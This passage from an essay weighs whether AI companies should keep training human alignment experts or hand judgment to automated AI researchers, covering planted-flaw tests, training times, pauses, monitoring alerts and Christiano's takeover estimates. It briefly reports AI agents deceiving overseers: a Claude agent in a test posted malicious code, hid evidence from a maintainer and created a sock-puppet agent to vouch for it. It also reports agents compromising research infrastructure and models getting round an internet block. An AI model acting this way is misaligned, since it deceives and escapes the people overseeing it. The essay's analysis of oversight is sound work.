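where *d* is the share of serious flaws that they notice. If they notice every flaw, about 300 studies are enough. If they notice half, they need about 600, and if they notice a tenth, about 3,000. If they notice none, no sample is large enough.

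The company wouldn't know *d*. It could slip studies with planted flaws into the sample, but this would measure only how well its reviewers catch that kind of flaw. If the reviewers' judgment declined over the years, they would find fewer flaws, and the AI judge would appear to be improving.

People could ask one AI whether to trust another, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the one they asked. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping automated alignment research safe and sound. Even a hand-off would require somebody to decide beforehand that the AI was ready to take over, and that decision may be impossible to reverse.

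If AI systems can devise training methods and run experiments, people may never have to relearn how to do so. A much smaller group could choose the measures, weigh the evidence and decide how far to trust the AI judge. But human experts have so far learned to do those things by doing research themselves. It isn't known whether people who had never done any could acquire the same judgment.

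## Would there be time to rebuild judgment once it was needed?

If an AI company let most of its human alignment expertise lapse and then discovered that it couldn't trust the AI judge that had taken over, it would have to train people again while its models kept improving. Weapons and rocket programmes have faced something similar, but for them delay was usually acceptable. Problems with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, but the old warheads stayed in service. NASA spent two years working out what had damaged the Orion capsule's heat shield, and flew no crew in it until that work was finished.

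A wrong safety assessment could be worse than a late one, because the system it clears might be able to resist correction. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings, argued this in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether the AI or the government was the problem.

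Christiano also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

So far, though, people have been able to correct such errors. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service they were running on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some of the training later resumed with tighter controls. As long as people can recover from failures this easily, a company has time to learn from them and act. Waiting becomes much riskier if the first serious failure involves a system that people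 can't shut down.

### Two pauses and a 22-month course

A company could try to make time to train people by pausing development. OpenAI paused twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The second pause came after experimental models got round a block on internet access. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

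The two pauses total 25 days, less than 4 per cent of the 22 months it took to train an alignment expert with a very effective AI tutor in the earlier illustration. A pause long enough for all of that training would have to last nearly fifty times as long as the one in August. OpenAI also needed the time for other work, such as securing its research systems and extending its monitoring.

The training time is uncertain. Some fellowships last about three months, but several people MATS Research interviewed thought that was too short even to tell who could work independently. The 28 researchers who competed against Anthropic's automated researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. A doctorate usually takes three to six years, and a weapons designer needs five to ten to become fully productive. Twenty-two months therefore seems possible for training a competent researcher, but optimistic for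 training someone whose verdict should decide whether to release a powerful model.

Some decisions leave no time for training. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible when people are unsure, but a team that couldn't recognise false alarms would keep stopping harmless work and might eventually start dismissing real alarms.

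### How much warning to expect

Christiano opened his first lecture by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes this definition in *Driverless*.

In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimated that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. If developers didn't slow down, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50 per cent if the companies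 take no proactive steps.

People would need alignment judgment before a takeover, while they could still refuse to train or release the system. Someone who began a 22-month course in December 2026 would finish in October 2028, about 13 months before the end of the three-year period that most worries Christiano. If they waited until early 2028 to begin, they would finish after that period had ended.

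These are one expert's estimates, and they imply that superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year, even if nobody slows down. Other forecasts have been far slower. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a Metaculus forecast that gave a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041. That forecast is a poor guide to the present because it predates most of the progress described here, but it shows how far expectations can move in a few years, and they could move back if progress stalls.

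Governments and companies could also create more time. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports "pacing the frontier", which would combine collective action by the leading companies with government measures so that safety keeps up with capabilities. But Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, not stopping. Christiano expects a slowdown to be painful once AI is improving itself rapidly, partly because somebody might steal the models or the methods for building them while their developer held back.

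### Why work might be worth more later

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives an early version of the argument for waiting. He compares planning for distant dangers to nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making AI safer and then learn that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same effort later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

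*TasteVal* found that the leading models' efficiency with experiments was doubling about every three months. If that continued, a set of experiments put off for a year would need a sixteenth of the computing. Money saved on training people could meanwhile pay for other protections, such as monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

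But Ord treats education as something to do early, because people who learn a skill sooner have longer to use it. He says the same of checking whether a field is heading in the right direction, and of recruiting people who will recruit others. He suggests that an hour of early recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

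Ord's case for early education covers only lasting improvements that need little upkeep. Alignment judgment probably needs a lot of upkeep, since the models keep changing and even veteran pilots lose thinking skills they don't practise. By that reasoning, it makes more sense to train people early in general habits, such as looking for a fault that several studies share, than in techniques for one generation of models. It also makes sense to train teachers early, because each can train others.

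Ord's case for delay has weakened since he wrote it. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk arrived. If Christiano is even roughly right, trainees today can practise on models only a few generations older than the ones they will have to judge, so difficulty seeing far ahead is a much weaker reason to wait.

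Some work also has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below, though he is less sure of this consideration than of his others. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* mentions an argument by Nate Soares that some necessary alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if AI speeds up the rest. Learning to judge research may be similar, since more tutors can't give one person several years of experience in a month.

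### Leike's plan and the replies

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a more direct case for relying on later AI labour. In *Alignment MVP*, he proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones, rather than try to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. This system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Leike said that alignment had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let organisations turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress.

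That August, OpenAI adopted the goal in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team that Leike and Ilya Sutskever were leading a year later. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years, largely by building an automated researcher. Those four years end in 2027. Automated researchers have already outperformed human ideas on alignment problems that have benchmarks, so at least part of Leike's plan has worked.

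Carlsmith also argues for this route on the grounds that a system matching top human researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also align this system, and would then have its help aligning the superintelligence. With that help, they might also succeed where they would have failed alone.

The argument is a good reason to automate alignment research, but not a reason for people to stop learning to do it. Carlsmith says the plan could fail for lack of data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. A company that waits for AI to supply the judgment may therefore lack the people it needs to train that AI.

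Leike conceded that much of the daily work in alignment resembles other machine-learning research, so a system that could automate one could probably automate the other. He expected AI research to be automated anyway, in which case his plan wouldn't change the overall pace. Even so, the AI that makes later alignment work more productive would also shorten the time available for it.

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's post, commenters on the plan disagreed about what people should do in the meantime. One thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that alignment work will do the most good once models can help with it. Another thought that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment research directly, because delegation could fail in many ways.

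A third commenter compared alignment with cryptography, in reply to someone who had insisted that good codes are easier to recognise than to invent. Cryptographers spent years working out which attacks a code must withstand, and the commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort. If alignment is similar, AI might quickly supply plenty of designs, but people would still need years to learn which ones to trust. Both commenters could be right, but the years spent learning what to look for matter more for timing.

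### Warning time and training time

Waiting to rebuild judgment works only if the warning time is longer than the training time. Warning time runs from the decision to start training until the day people have to use their judgment. The numbers below, including the 22 months, are illustrative.

- With 6 months' warning, the training finishes 16 months too late.
- With 24 months' warning, it finishes 2 months early.
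- With 48 months' warning, it finishes 26 months early, which leaves time to train a second group.

The 24-month case leaves little room for error. If recruitment takes three months, the trainees finish a month late. If the AI tutor only doubles the speed of learning on questions with checkable answers, the course takes about 34 months and ends 10 months late. The company also has to recognise the warning. Having lost its alignment judgment, it may accept a reassuring report that would have alarmed an expert, and so start later than it could have.

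Starting early doesn't always help, though. Suppose a company can begin training people now or wait for an alarm that comes in 12 months. Trainees who start now will be ready in 22 months, and those who start at the alarm will be ready in 34. Starting now makes a difference only if the company first needs their judgment between months 22 and 34, because neither group would be ready before then and both would be ready afterward.

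Christiano's shortest estimates therefore support training beginners less than they might seem to. If superintelligence arrives within a year, a 22-month course that starts today won't produce an expert in time, although a half-trained researcher may still be useful. A company that expects superintelligence that soon would do better to keep its existing experts in practice and give them the authority to stop a release. New training is most valuable to people who expect superintelligence in two to five years, or who can't rule that out.

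### Who would teach the new experts

The rule assumes that somebody can teach. Suppose, again for illustration, that each expert can mentor two people per 22-month cycle, and everyone who finishes can mentor two more in the next. A group of *N* experts then triples every cycle, reaching *N* × 3ᵏ after *k* cycles. Six months is too short for a cycle, 24 months allows one, and 48 months allows two.

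| Experts when the warning comes | After 6 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 450 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

A field that starts with 500 experts and gets six months' warning ends up with more experts than one that starts with 50 and gets four years' warning. Starting with ten times as many experts raises the final number slightly more than two cycles of training would.

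Real growth would be slower. Some trainees would drop out or turn out to have poor judgment, and few people can mentor well as soon as they finish their own training. In an emergency, the company would also need its experts to examine the models. If only half had time to teach, 50 experts would become 100 in the first cycle instead of 150.

The top row changes if AI can replace the mentors. A company with no experts could then train as many people as it could recruit, but they would still need 22 months. For now, AI agents often need human help with research. Help Net Security reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of their successes on tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents are improving fast, and teaching is a different job from research. But if an AI tutor also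 needed occasional correction, a company with no experts would have nobody who could tell when it was wrong.

### Keeping a small group in practice

A company could take a middle course between training hundreds of people and training none by keeping a standing group of perhaps 50 alignment experts who still do some research themselves. They could answer the 30-minute alerts, check a sample of the work the AI judge approves, and become mentors if the company needed more people. The weapons programme did something like this for its idle technicians at the Pantex plant.

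Fifty people who work together could come to share the same blind spots. To reduce that risk, the company could recruit them from rival schools of alignment research and have some of them learn without its usual AI tutor. It would also have to protect their research time, because they might lose the skill it was paying them to keep if they spent all day approving AI-written reports.

Recording research decisions would help later researchers. OpenAI has begun to move in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any leading-edge reinforcement-learning run continues, though it acknowledges that making safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. A record would be more useful for training researchers if it also listed the options the team rejected, the result the team expected and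 how confident they were, and what would have changed their minds. Trainees could then make the same decision from the same evidence and compare their forecasts with what happened. The records would also ease the shortage of examples that Carlsmith worries about.

Such records would still leave gaps, as the F-1 drawings did, because researchers may fail to mention whatever seems obvious to them.

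Regular exercises without AI would maintain the group's skills and show whether they were declining. Members might spend one working day in ten auditing models with planted flaws, predicting the results of studies they hadn't read, or sorting real alarms from false ones under time pressure. For 50 people, that would cost as much as five full-time salaries. The exercises would have the same limits as other tests that use planted flaws, so good scores wouldn't prove that the group could judge a much more capable system. Falling scores would be more informative, because a company could learn from them that its experts were losing their judgment before it faced a dangerous model.
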